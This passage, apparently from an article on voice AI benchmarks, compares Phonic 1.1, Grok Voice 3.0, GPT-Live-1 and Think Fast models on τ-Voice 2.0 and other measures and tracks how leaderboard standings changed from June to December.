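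The calculation also shows that nearly all of Phonic 1.1's lead over Grok Voice 3.0 comes from scoring about 20 points higher on τ-Voice 2.0. The two models are within two points of each other on puzzles, task success and converted preference. GPT-Live-1's lead over Grok is harder to interpret because GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions that the other models don't.

In June, Think Fast 1.0 led every competitor on version 1.0 of the benchmark with 52.1%. In xAI's July comparison, only Think Fast 2.0 had passed it on this test, and OpenAI's and Google's models were still behind. Eight models from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Phonic and SpaceXSI now have higher scores on the December leaderboard.
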